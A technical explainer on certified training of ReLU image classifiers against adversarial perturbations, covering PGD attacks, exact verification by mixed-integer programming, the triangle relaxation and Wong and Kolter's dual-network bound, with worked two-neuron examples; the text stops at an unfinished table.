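# Training provably robust neural networks with convex relaxations, and the limits of the method

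## What it means to prove a classifier robust

Certified training trains a neural network so that one can afterwards prove, for a given input, that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. It grew out of a weakness in image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return a label. Tiny changes to the pixels, chosen on purpose, make even very accurate classifiers fail. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) showed how to train networks of several layers together with such proofs. The method computes an upper limit on the harm that any allowed change could do, and adjusts the network's weights to lower that limit.

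### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

The classifiers in question are ReLU networks. Such a network takes a vector x of pixel values between 0 and 1 and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

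z₁ = x,  ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ₊₁ = max(ẑᵢ₊₁, 0)

The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs a vector f(x) with one score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, an input has 784 pixels and the output has ten scores. If t is the true class and j is another class, the margin over j is fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x). The prediction is correct when every margin is positive.

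In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that look almost identical to a correctly classified image but are misclassified. They searched for them by numerical optimisation and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. On one small digit classifier, optimised changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

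*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of these networks. If a classifier is exactly linear, with margin w·x, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε lowers the margin most by moving each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The margin then drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the drop is about 3.9, although each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average.

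The same limit on the attacker, at most ε per pixel, is the usual one for deep networks too. In symbols, the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ (the maximum norm) is the largest absolute entry of δ, and ε is the perturbation radius. An input is robust at radius ε if every margin stays positive for every allowed δ:

fₜ(x + δ) − fⱼ(x + δ) > 0  for all j ≠ t and all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For a linear classifier, one subtraction is enough to determine whether it is robust at a given input. This doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, because the effective weights on the input change whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

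### Attacks bound the worst case from below

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases, and let the loss L be a number that grows as the network favours wrong classes. The aim is to

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, t), of  max { L(f(x + δ), t) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

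The attacker solves the inner maximisation while the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum is small enough, no allowed attack succeeds. But the loss has many local maxima as a function of δ, so finding one does not guarantee that it is the largest.

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the radius and changes every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that has changed by more than the radius back to the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training updates the weights on the points PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to regard PGD as about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

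PGD's final point lies within the radius, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust there. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) pointed out that minimizing a lower bound favors weights for which the bound is loosest. Training may therefore end at weights that make the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples.

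Something similar had happened repeatedly by early 2018. Defensive distillation, a well-known defence from 2016, fell to new attacks within about a year. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine owed their apparent strength to missing or useless gradients. Some inserted a non-differentiable step and others added randomness, so PGD stalled even though adversarial examples existed within the radius. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around these gradient problems and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

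Adversarial training did well in the same study. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But a user in 2018 could not tell in advance which defences would last. Athalye and colleagues observed that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Wong and Kolter, and Raghunathan and colleagues, both gave this "arms race" as their reason for wanting proofs.

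### Certificates bound it from above

A proof has to account for every allowed δ at once, and relaxation makes this feasible. The class scores that a network can actually produce within the radius form a complicated, non-convex set. One encloses that set in a larger and simpler one, for instance by replacing each ReLU with a triangle, and finds the smallest margin over the larger set. If even this margin is positive for every rival class, the input has a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. If it is negative, the input may or may not be robust, since the offending scores may be ones that no real input produces. The true worst case thus sits between two computable numbers:

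loss at the point PGD finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ worst loss over the relaxed set

Training on the upper bound of the worst-case loss avoids the difficulty that Raghunathan and colleagues described. A loose bound overstates that loss, so it can waste training effort, but it cannot make the network look robust where an adversarial example exists.

The main papers appeared within 15 months. Wong and Kolter posted their method in November 2017, and Raghunathan and colleagues posted a certificate for networks with one hidden layer in January 2018. In May 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues) extended the November method to larger networks. In October 2018, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues) got better results from a much cruder bound. In February 2019, *A Convex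 Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues) measured the best results a whole family of relaxations could achieve.

Papers in this field usually report three error rates on a set of test images. Clean error is the share of unperturbed images that the network gets wrong. PGD error is the share it gets wrong after PGD has perturbed them. Certified error is the share that the network misclassifies or for which the method finds no certificate. It is an upper bound on the error that any attack within the radius can cause on those images. For an ordinary MNIST network, Wong and Kolter reported a clean error of 1.07%, a PGD error of 81.68% at ε = 0.1, and a certified error of 100%, meaning that their bound certified none of the images. After training on the bound, the same architecture had a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and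 a certified error of 5.82%.

The truth for that second network lies somewhere from 4.11% to 5.82%, and it is known. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, settled every one of the 10,000 test images and arrived at 4.38%. PGD had missed 27 images for which an adversarial example exists, and the relaxation had failed to certify 144 that are in fact robust. They did the same for networks of this architecture that Wong and Kolter's method had trained at larger radii:

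| Radius ε | PGD error | Exact error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The lower bound from PGD and the upper bound from the relaxation both get further from the true worst-case error as the radius grows. At ε = 0.4, PGD understates that error by almost ten percentage points, which is a lot for an attack that people often use to estimate the worst case, and the relaxation overstates it by more than thirteen.

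### Exact answers and what they cost

The method of Tjeng and colleagues is a complete verifier, one that always settles whether an input is robust if it has enough time. It rewrites the question as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the number ẑ entering a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0, so that the unit may be on or off. The verifier adds a variable a that must equal 0 or 1, and describes the output z by four inequalities:

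z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces z = ẑ, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0, so the inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. A solver then searches over the choices of a. Other complete verifiers build on satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The best known is Reluplex, which postpones the on-or-off decision for each unit because that decision often proves unnecessary. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested it on prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Salman and colleagues noted that Reluplex can still need several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation of one input to a network of that size.

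There is a general reason this takes so much computation. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes linear and the question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But with n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a fast general method would also give fast methods for every other problem in NP, including many for which decades of work have found none.

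Their argument translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ equal 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that fails, a single ReLU computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. All the clauses hold when these outputs add up to the number of clauses. Because real inputs vary continuously, the construction also needs units that force each input to be 0 or 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found that the original units mistakenly let through every value in between. They replaced them with units that compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof and showed that the problem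 stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm settles every such question in time polynomial in the size of the network.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that exact verification remains hard even when small random noise is added to every weight and bias, so the difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights. The proof assumes only that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly (NP ⊄ BPP). The theorem is about the worst networks an adversary could construct, and typical trained networks may well be easier to verify.

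Tjeng and colleagues took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, on eight processors, to check the ε = 0.1 network in the table, because on average only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could be either active or inactive under the allowed perturbations. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had an average of 546 such ReLUs. Checking it took an average of 136 seconds per image, and some images were still unresolved at the time limit.

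Either figure is tolerable for a single check at the end of training. But training requires a new estimate of the worst case each time an image is used, because the weights have changed since the last one. Wong and Kolter made 100 passes over MNIST's 60,000 training images, which would take roughly 240 days at 3.5 seconds per estimate. Their method took about five hours on one graphics card.

### What a certificate leaves out

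A certificate holds for one input, one radius and one kind of perturbation. Wong and Kolter listed other researchers' attacks that a bound on the maximum norm does not cover, such as specially made spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, and rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Shifting a digit sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values from black to white, far more than ε = 0.1 allows, although a person would hardly notice. Researchers chose the norm as a stand-in for "looks the same to a human" largely because it is easy to write down.

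A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same throughout the allowed region, but that class may be wrong. A digit classifier that always answers "7" would have a certificate for every image at every radius, yet its clean error would be about 90%. Certified error therefore counts a misclassified image as an error even if the prediction is stable.

When a classifier is deployed, the true label is unknown, so one can only certify that the predicted class stays the same within ε of the input. Such certificates can still be used to catch attacks. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly classified image by at most ε and changes its predicted class. The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different predicted class, so the altered image cannot have a certificate. Rejecting every input without a certificate therefore catches all such attacks, but it also rejects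 some harmless images.

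## Replacing each ReLU by a triangle: the convex outer polytope

The certificate of Wong and Kolter starts from the set of all score vectors that a network can produce while the input varies within the radius. They call this set the adversarial polytope:

Z(x) = { f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

An attacker who wants the network to answer j instead of the true class t looks for the point of this set with the smallest margin fₜ − fⱼ. The margin is linear in the scores, so it would be easy to minimise if the set were convex with flat sides. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the adversarial polytope usually doesn't. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). As x rises from −1 to 1, the output moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0), so the reachable set is L-shaped. It isn't convex,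 because no input produces (0.5, 0.5), the point halfway between its two ends.

Replacing the adversarial polytope with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, would not change the worst margin. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the original set, so its margin is an average of their margins and can't be below the smallest of them. But this also means that a fast way to compute with the hull would be a fast way to verify networks exactly, which is an NP-complete problem. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives this as the reason why most methods relax smaller pieces of the network, such as single neurons.

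### The triangle relaxation of one neuron

Let ẑ be the number entering a ReLU and z the number leaving it, and suppose we have proved that l ≤ ẑ ≤ u. For the first hidden layer, these pre-activation bounds follow directly from the weights and the radius, and for later layers a verifier can compute them with the same kind of relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its graph is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the equation z = max(ẑ, 0) by three inequalities:

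z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l)

The first two constraints keep the point (ẑ, z) on or above the bent line. The third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together they leave the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No smaller convex region would work, because any convex set that contains the graph contains these corners and therefore the whole triangle.

The error is largest at ẑ = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero and the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this maximum error is 1. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, it is less than 0.1, so a neuron that is almost always on adds little looseness.

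The same triangle comes out of the mixed-integer encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used for exact verification. Keep its two upper limits, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a), but let a take any value from 0 to 1. The first limit requires a ≥ z/u, and the second requires a ≤ (ẑ − l − z)/(−l). Both can hold only if

z/u ≤ (ẑ − l − z)/(−l)

and multiplying out gives (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l), the sloping side of the triangle. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also proves the converse, that every point of the triangle has a suitable a. Dropping the whole-number requirement therefore costs exactly as much precision as drawing the triangles.

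The relaxation is exact for stable neurons. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and z = ẑ. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. The third inequality would be wrong for a neuron with l > 0, since at ẑ = l it would force z to zero although the true output is l. The published code from Locus Lab (2019), Kolter's research group, avoids this by replacing l with min(l, 0) and u with max(u, 0). The three inequalities then reduce to the correct straight line in both stable cases. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear over the region, the adversarial polytope is convex, and the relaxation of the full network is exact.

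### The linear program for one rival class

Once triangles have replaced all the unstable ReLUs, the scores that the network could still output form a larger set, which Wong and Kolter call the convex outer adversarial polytope. Finding its smallest margin is a linear program. Let z₁ be the perturbed input and ẑₖ the vector of scores. For true class t and rival class j, the program is:

minimise (ẑₖ)ₜ − (ẑₖ)ⱼ subject to

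- x − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x + ε, for every pixel
- ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, for every layer i = 1, …, k − 1
- z = 0, for every hidden neuron with u ≤ 0
- z = ẑ, for every hidden neuron with l ≥ 0
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l), for every unstable neuron

For any allowed perturbation, the values inside the network satisfy every constraint of the program, because the true output of a ReLU always lies in its triangle. The feasible set therefore includes every real attack, along with many combinations of values that no input produces, so the program's minimum can't be higher than the true worst margin. An MNIST image needs nine programs, one for each rival class, and is certified if all nine minima are positive.

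A negative minimum is inconclusive, because the solver may have put some neuron at a point inside its triangle that the real ReLU never reaches. One can run the real network on the input from the solver's solution. If the network misclassifies it, that input is an adversarial example. If the network classifies it correctly, some other input may still be adversarial.

### Ehlers's use of the triangle in a complete verifier

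*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the three inequalities to speed up exact verification. Its tool, Planet, combines a linear programming solver with a satisfiability solver. The satisfiability solver fixes neurons as on or off, one at a time. Before each new choice, the linear programming solver checks whether any values fit the choices made so far, using triangles for the undecided neurons. If none do, no real input fits either, and Planet discards every way of completing those choices. It also records which choices conflicted so that it never tries that combination again. Once every neuron is decided, the linear program describes the network exactly, so loose triangles can slow Planet down but can't make its answer wrong.

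Ehlers tested this on 500 questions about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on the plain encoding. Adding the relaxation's linear constraints made Gurobi slightly faster than Planet on most of the questions, so much of the gain came from the constraints rather than from Planet's search. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that one image of a 3 could not become a 4 if each pixel away from the border changed by at most 0.08. With a limit of 0.12, it was still running after four hours.

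Wong and Kolter used Ehlers's triangle relaxation without the search. The triangle relaxation is still the usual point of comparison. For example, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares its own relaxation with Ehlers's.

### A network with two neurons

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to solve by hand, and it already shows the relaxation failing on a robust input. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is the region of radius 1 around the input (0, 0). The network computes

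z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0),  z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),  margin = b − z₁ − z₂

In this example the subscripts number the neurons, not the layers, and b is a constant we can vary. There is only one rival class, and the margin of the unperturbed input is b. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two neurons in its running example, and also lets pixels run from −1 to 1 to make the analysis easier to follow.

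The attacker wants to maximize z₁ + z₂. If both neurons are on, x₂ cancels and the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. If both are off, the sum is 0. The attacker can reach 2 at x = (1, 0), where each neuron outputs 1, so the exact maximum is 2 and the true worst margin is b − 2.

For the relaxation, both ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2. With l = −2 and u = 2, the sloping sides of the triangles are

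z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,  z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The linear program attains this value at x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, which satisfies the other inequalities because 1.5 is above both 0 and ẑ = 1. The relaxed worst margin is therefore b − 3, which is 1 less than the true worst margin.

| Constant b | True worst margin | Minimum of the linear program | Robust? | Certified? |
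|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | yes | no |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | no | no |

The program's minimum is negative for both b = 2.5 and b = 1.5, but only the network with b = 1.5 has an adversarial example. Running that real network on the solver's input, x = (1, 0), gives a margin of −0.5, so this input is an adversarial example. With b = 2.5, the real network's margin at the same input is 0.5, so the input is not an attack, but the relaxation still can't rule one out elsewhere.

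The extra unit arises because the relaxation lets both neurons output 1.5 on an input of 1. The point (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two corners of the triangle, one quarter of (−2, 0) and three quarters of (2, 2). The relaxed solution uses this mixture for both neurons at once, which no mixture of real inputs could do. The first neuron receives 2 only at x = (1, 1) and −2 only at x = (−1, −1), and at both points the second neuron receives and outputs 0. The triangles don't capture this because each one depends only on the range of its own neuron. Later in 2019, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, made the same point in general: the triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but it ignores how the inputs to different neurons in a layer depend on one another. Salman and colleagues measured how much precision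 any method loses by relaxing each activation separately.

Errors made in one layer also enlarge the triangles in the next. We can add a third neuron to the example, with input z₁ + z₂ − 2.5. The true input never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always off and should add no error. But the relaxation only gives the bound z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3, so the upper bound on the new neuron's input is 0.5. The verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, and the neuron's triangle allows outputs of up to 0.5 even though the real output is always zero.

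Locus Lab ran the full linear program on a slightly larger toy problem. The group scattered twelve points in a square, assigned each to one of two classes at random, and trained an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons to separate them. The program certified eight of the twelve points at a radius of 0.08. For three of the others, a plot showed the decision boundary cutting through the allowed region, so no valid method could have certified them. The region around the fourth lay entirely on the correct side of the boundary, but the program still failed to certify it.

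### Why the bound loosens as the radius grows

Moving the centre of the two-neuron example from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) shows how looseness depends on the radius. Both neurons now receive 0.5 when there is no perturbation, and their inputs range from 0.5 − 2ε to 0.5 + 2ε. Up to ε = 0.25, neither neuron can switch off, so the linear program is exact. Beyond that, both are unstable. For ε between 0.25 and 0.5, the same steps as before give

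exact maximum of z₁ + z₂ = 1 + 2ε,  maximum over the triangles = 0.75 + 3ε

The gap is ε − 0.25, which rises from zero at ε = 0.25 to 0.25 at ε = 0.5. Around the original centre (0, 0), both neurons are exactly at the bend, so they are unstable at any radius. The exact maximum there is 2ε and the triangles allow 3ε, so the gap is ε.

Wong and Kolter drew the corresponding pictures for deeper networks with random weights, each with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. Because there were only two inputs, they could cover the allowed region with a dense grid of points and plot nearly everything the network can output. Because there were only two outputs, they could draw the true set and the convex outer polytope on the same flat plot, which they did for ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The outer polytope follows the true set closely at the smallest radius and extends far beyond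 it at the largest.

A larger perturbation radius loosens the relaxation through two effects that compound. It widens the pre-activation bounds, so more neurons become unstable and need a triangle, and the triangles of already unstable neurons grow. A triangle's area is −lu/2, so doubling both bounds quadruples it.

Wong and Kolter warned against drawing strong conclusions from random networks, because training changes which neurons are unstable and by how much. But ordinary training doesn't make the relaxation tight. Locus Lab described the relaxation as far too loose to be useful on typical networks trained on real data, and said solving the linear programs is too slow to repeat throughout training.

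## Bounding the linear program with a dual network

To avoid solving linear programs at every training step, Wong and Kolter used weak duality. By this standard result, suitable weights on a linear program's constraints always give a lower bound on its minimum, even if they aren't the best weights. In a ReLU network, one backward pass produces suitable weights.

### Weak duality

The two-neuron example has a short proof of this kind. Adding the sloping sides of its two triangles and using x₁ ≤ 1 gave z₁ + z₂ ≤ 3, so the margin b − z₁ − z₂ is at least b − 3. Other combinations of the same constraints give other valid bounds. For instance, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and the margin is at least b − 4, which is a weaker bound.

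The same idea works for any linear program that minimises an objective. We write each inequality constraint as an expression that must be at most zero, and each equality constraint as an expression that must equal zero. We then multiply each expression by a number, called its multiplier, and add the products to the objective. Multipliers for inequalities must be zero or positive, while those for equalities can have either sign. At any point that satisfies the constraints, the inequality products are at most zero and the equality products are zero, so the total is no larger than the objective. The smallest value of this total over all points, including those that violate the constraints, is therefore a lower bound on the program's minimum.

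The total is linear in the variables, so if any variable has a nonzero coefficient, the total has no lower limit and the bound is useless. If every coefficient is zero, only a constant remains, and that constant is the bound. The dual program maximizes this constant over the multipliers that set every coefficient to zero. Any such multipliers are a feasible point of the dual, and by weak duality, every feasible point gives a valid bound.

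For a linear program with a finite minimum, the best multipliers give a bound equal to that minimum, which is called strong duality. Salman and colleagues proved that this also holds, under mild conditions, for convex relaxations of other activation functions. Using the dual therefore loosens the bound only when the multipliers are not the best ones.

This makes the dual much safer to solve approximately. If a solver stops early on the dual at a feasible point with a positive constant, the image is certified. If it stops early on the original program, it has only found some values that satisfy the constraints. Even if their margin is positive, other values may have a negative margin, so this isn't a certificate.

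### One multiplier for each constraint

Let c be the vector with 1 in the position of the true class t, −1 in the position of the rival class j, and 0 elsewhere. The margin is then cᵀẑₖ, where the superscript T marks a transpose. Wong and Kolter gave each constraint of the linear program a multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | νᵢ₊₁, of either sign |
| z₁ ≤ x + ε | ξ⁺ ≥ 0 |
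| z₁ ≥ x − ε | ξ⁻ ≥ 0 |
| z ≥ 0, for an unstable neuron | μ ≥ 0 |
| z ≥ ẑ, for an unstable neuron | τ ≥ 0 |
| (u − l)z ≤ u(ẑ − l), for an unstable neuron | λ ≥ 0 |

The coefficient of every variable must be zero. Writing ν̂ᵢ for Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, this gives four conditions:

- νₖ = −c, from the scores ẑₖ
- (u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂, from the output z of each unstable neuron
- ν = uλ − τ, from the input ẑ of each unstable neuron
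- ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂₁, from the pixels z₁

(Wong and Kolter's appendix has μ instead of τ in the third condition, a slip that doesn't affect their result.) Stable neurons are simpler. If a neuron is always on, z = ẑ, so ν = ν̂. If it is always off, its input has no effect on later layers, so ν = 0.

One can satisfy these conditions by working from the last layer to the first. The first condition gives νₖ. Multiplying by the transposed weights gives ν̂ for the layer below. For each unstable neuron in that layer, the second and third conditions then determine ν from ν̂ by a rule that depends on the sign of ν̂.

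If ν̂ is positive, the simplest choice is μ = τ = 0 and λ = ν̂/(u − l). The third condition then gives ν = uν̂/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, we can set λ = 0, so μ and τ must add up to −ν̂. Let α ∈ [0, 1] be τ's share of that sum. The third condition then gives ν = αν̂.

For each neuron, these choices use either the triangle's upper side or its lower sides, but never both. Wong and Kolter justified this by complementarity, the rule that at the optimum a constraint can have a nonzero multiplier only if it holds with equality. A point in the triangle can lie on both the upper side and a lower side only at the corners (l, 0) and (u, u). Because of these corners, the restriction could occasionally exclude the best multipliers, but the bound stays valid because the multipliers used are still feasible.

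### A leaky ReLU network run backwards

The recursion has the form of a neural network whose input is −c and whose layers run in reverse order:

νₖ = −c,  ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁ for i = k − 1, …, 1

with the following rule for each hidden neuron:

- ν = 0, if the neuron is always off
- ν = ν̂, if it is always on
- ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l), if it is unstable and ν̂ ≥ 0
- ν = αν̂, if it is unstable and ν̂ < 0

Wong and Kolter called this the dual network. The rule for an unstable neuron is a kind of leaky ReLU, which multiplies positive inputs by one slope and negative inputs by another.

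The dual network uses almost the same recursion as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. Both multiply by the transposed weights at each layer. At each ReLU, backpropagation passes the number on unchanged if the unit is on and replaces it with zero if the unit is off. The dual network does the same at stable neurons and differs only at unstable ones.

The attacker can lower the margin by increasing a neuron's output if ν̂ is positive, or by decreasing it if ν̂ is negative. The upper side of the triangle limits the increase, and the lower sides limit the decrease.

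### What each term of the bound means

Once all the coefficients are zero, the remaining constant is the bound J:

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l · max(ν, 0)

The first sum runs over the layers and the last over the unstable neurons. The ℓ₁ norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂₁.

The first term is the contribution of the biases to the margin, and the second is that of the unperturbed image x. The dual network supplies the weights in both terms, so each hidden neuron acts as a linear unit whose slope comes from the backward pass.

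The third term, −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, is the most that the margin of this linear network can fall when every pixel changes by up to ε. The formula is the same as for a linear classifier, and it comes from the multipliers ξ⁺ and ξ⁻, whose difference must equal ν̂₁. The bound is tightest when at most one of them is nonzero for each pixel. The weaker bound in the two-neuron example, b − 4, was 1 lower than necessary because it used both x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1.

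The last term is a penalty for the unstable neurons with positive ν. For each one, the bound multiplies the triangle's largest error, −ul/(u − l), by ν̂ and subtracts the result, −lν, from the margin. Wong and Kolter wrote that these neurons "cheat" by lying on the upper part of the triangle. Without unstable neurons, the penalty disappears and J is the exact worst margin.

In the two-neuron example, z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, but the subscripts on ν count layers. Layer 1 is the input, layer 2 contains both neurons and layer 3 is the margin. W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W₂ is (−1, −1), and the only bias is b, in the last layer. Because the network outputs the margin itself, c = 1. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so u/(u − l) = 0.5. The backward pass is:

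- ν₃ = −1
- ν̂₂ = W₂ᵀν₃ = (1, 1)
- ν₂ = (0.5, 0.5)
- ν̂₁ = W₁ᵀν₂ = (1, 0)

The bias contributes b, and the input term is zero because x = (0, 0). The norm of ν̂₁ is 1, so the perturbation term is −1. Each neuron has a penalty of −2 × 0.5 = −1. In total,

J = b − 1 − 2 = b − 3

This equals the minimum of the linear program, so using the backward pass does not loosen the bound here. The same numbers appear in the proof by hand, where the two sloping sides add up to x₁ + 2. The coefficient of x₁ is the first entry of ν̂₁, and the constant 2 is the total penalty.

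Moving the centre of the region to (0.5, 0) and shrinking the radius to 0.5 makes the input term nonzero. Both neurons then have l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the slope is 0.75 and ν̂₁ = (1.5, 0). The input, perturbation and penalty terms are each −0.75, so J = b − 2.25. The linear program again gives the same value.

The method needs only a small change to handle an attacker limited by another norm, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Wong and Kolter replaced the ℓ₁ norm of ν̂₁ with the dual norm, which measures the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can make to a linear function. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself. Suppose the attacker in the two-neuron example can move (x₁, x₂) a Euclidean distance of at most 1 from the origin. The pre-activation bounds narrow to ±√2, the slope is still 0.5, and ν̂₁ is still (1, 0). The lower bound on the margin becomes b − 1 − √2, or about b − 2.41,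 while the true worst margin is b − 2.

### The free slope α

In the example, α never entered the calculation because ν̂₂ was positive. It matters when the attacker wants a neuron's output to be low. Adding α times the constraint z ≥ ẑ to (1 − α) times the constraint z ≥ 0 gives

z ≥ αẑ

This is a line through the origin with slope α, which lies on or below the graph of the ReLU for every α from 0 to 1. Salman and colleagues showed that the dual network gives the same bound as a calculation with two lines per neuron: this lower line and the sloping upper side of the triangle. The calculation starts with the margin and works back layer by layer, replacing each hidden output with whichever line makes the margin smaller, until the expression depends only on the pixels.

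A negative ν̂ adds no penalty to J, whatever the value of α. The choice only affects the number that the neuron passes to earlier layers. Wong and Kolter fixed it at

α = u/(u − l)

which makes the lower line parallel to the sloping side. The rule for an unstable neuron is then ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l) for either sign of ν̂, so the whole backward pass is linear.

The fixed slope can make the bound looser than necessary. In the two-neuron network, the minimum of z₁ + z₂ is 0, because ReLU outputs can't be negative and both are zero at the origin. The signs in the dual network are now reversed, so ν̂₂ = (−1, −1) and ν₂ = (−α, −α). The input layer has ν̂₁ = (−2α, 0), and the bound is J = −2α. The fixed slope of 0.5 gives J = −1, while α = 0 gives J = 0, the true minimum.

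Setting α = 0 everywhere isn't the answer, however. Suppose the region is centred on (0.7, 0) with radius 0.5. Both neurons now have l = −0.3 and u = 1.7, and the bound is J = 0.4α. The best slope is 1, and the fixed slope of 0.85 comes close to it:

| Region | Bound with α = 0 | Bound with fixed slope | Bound with α = 1 | True minimum of z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
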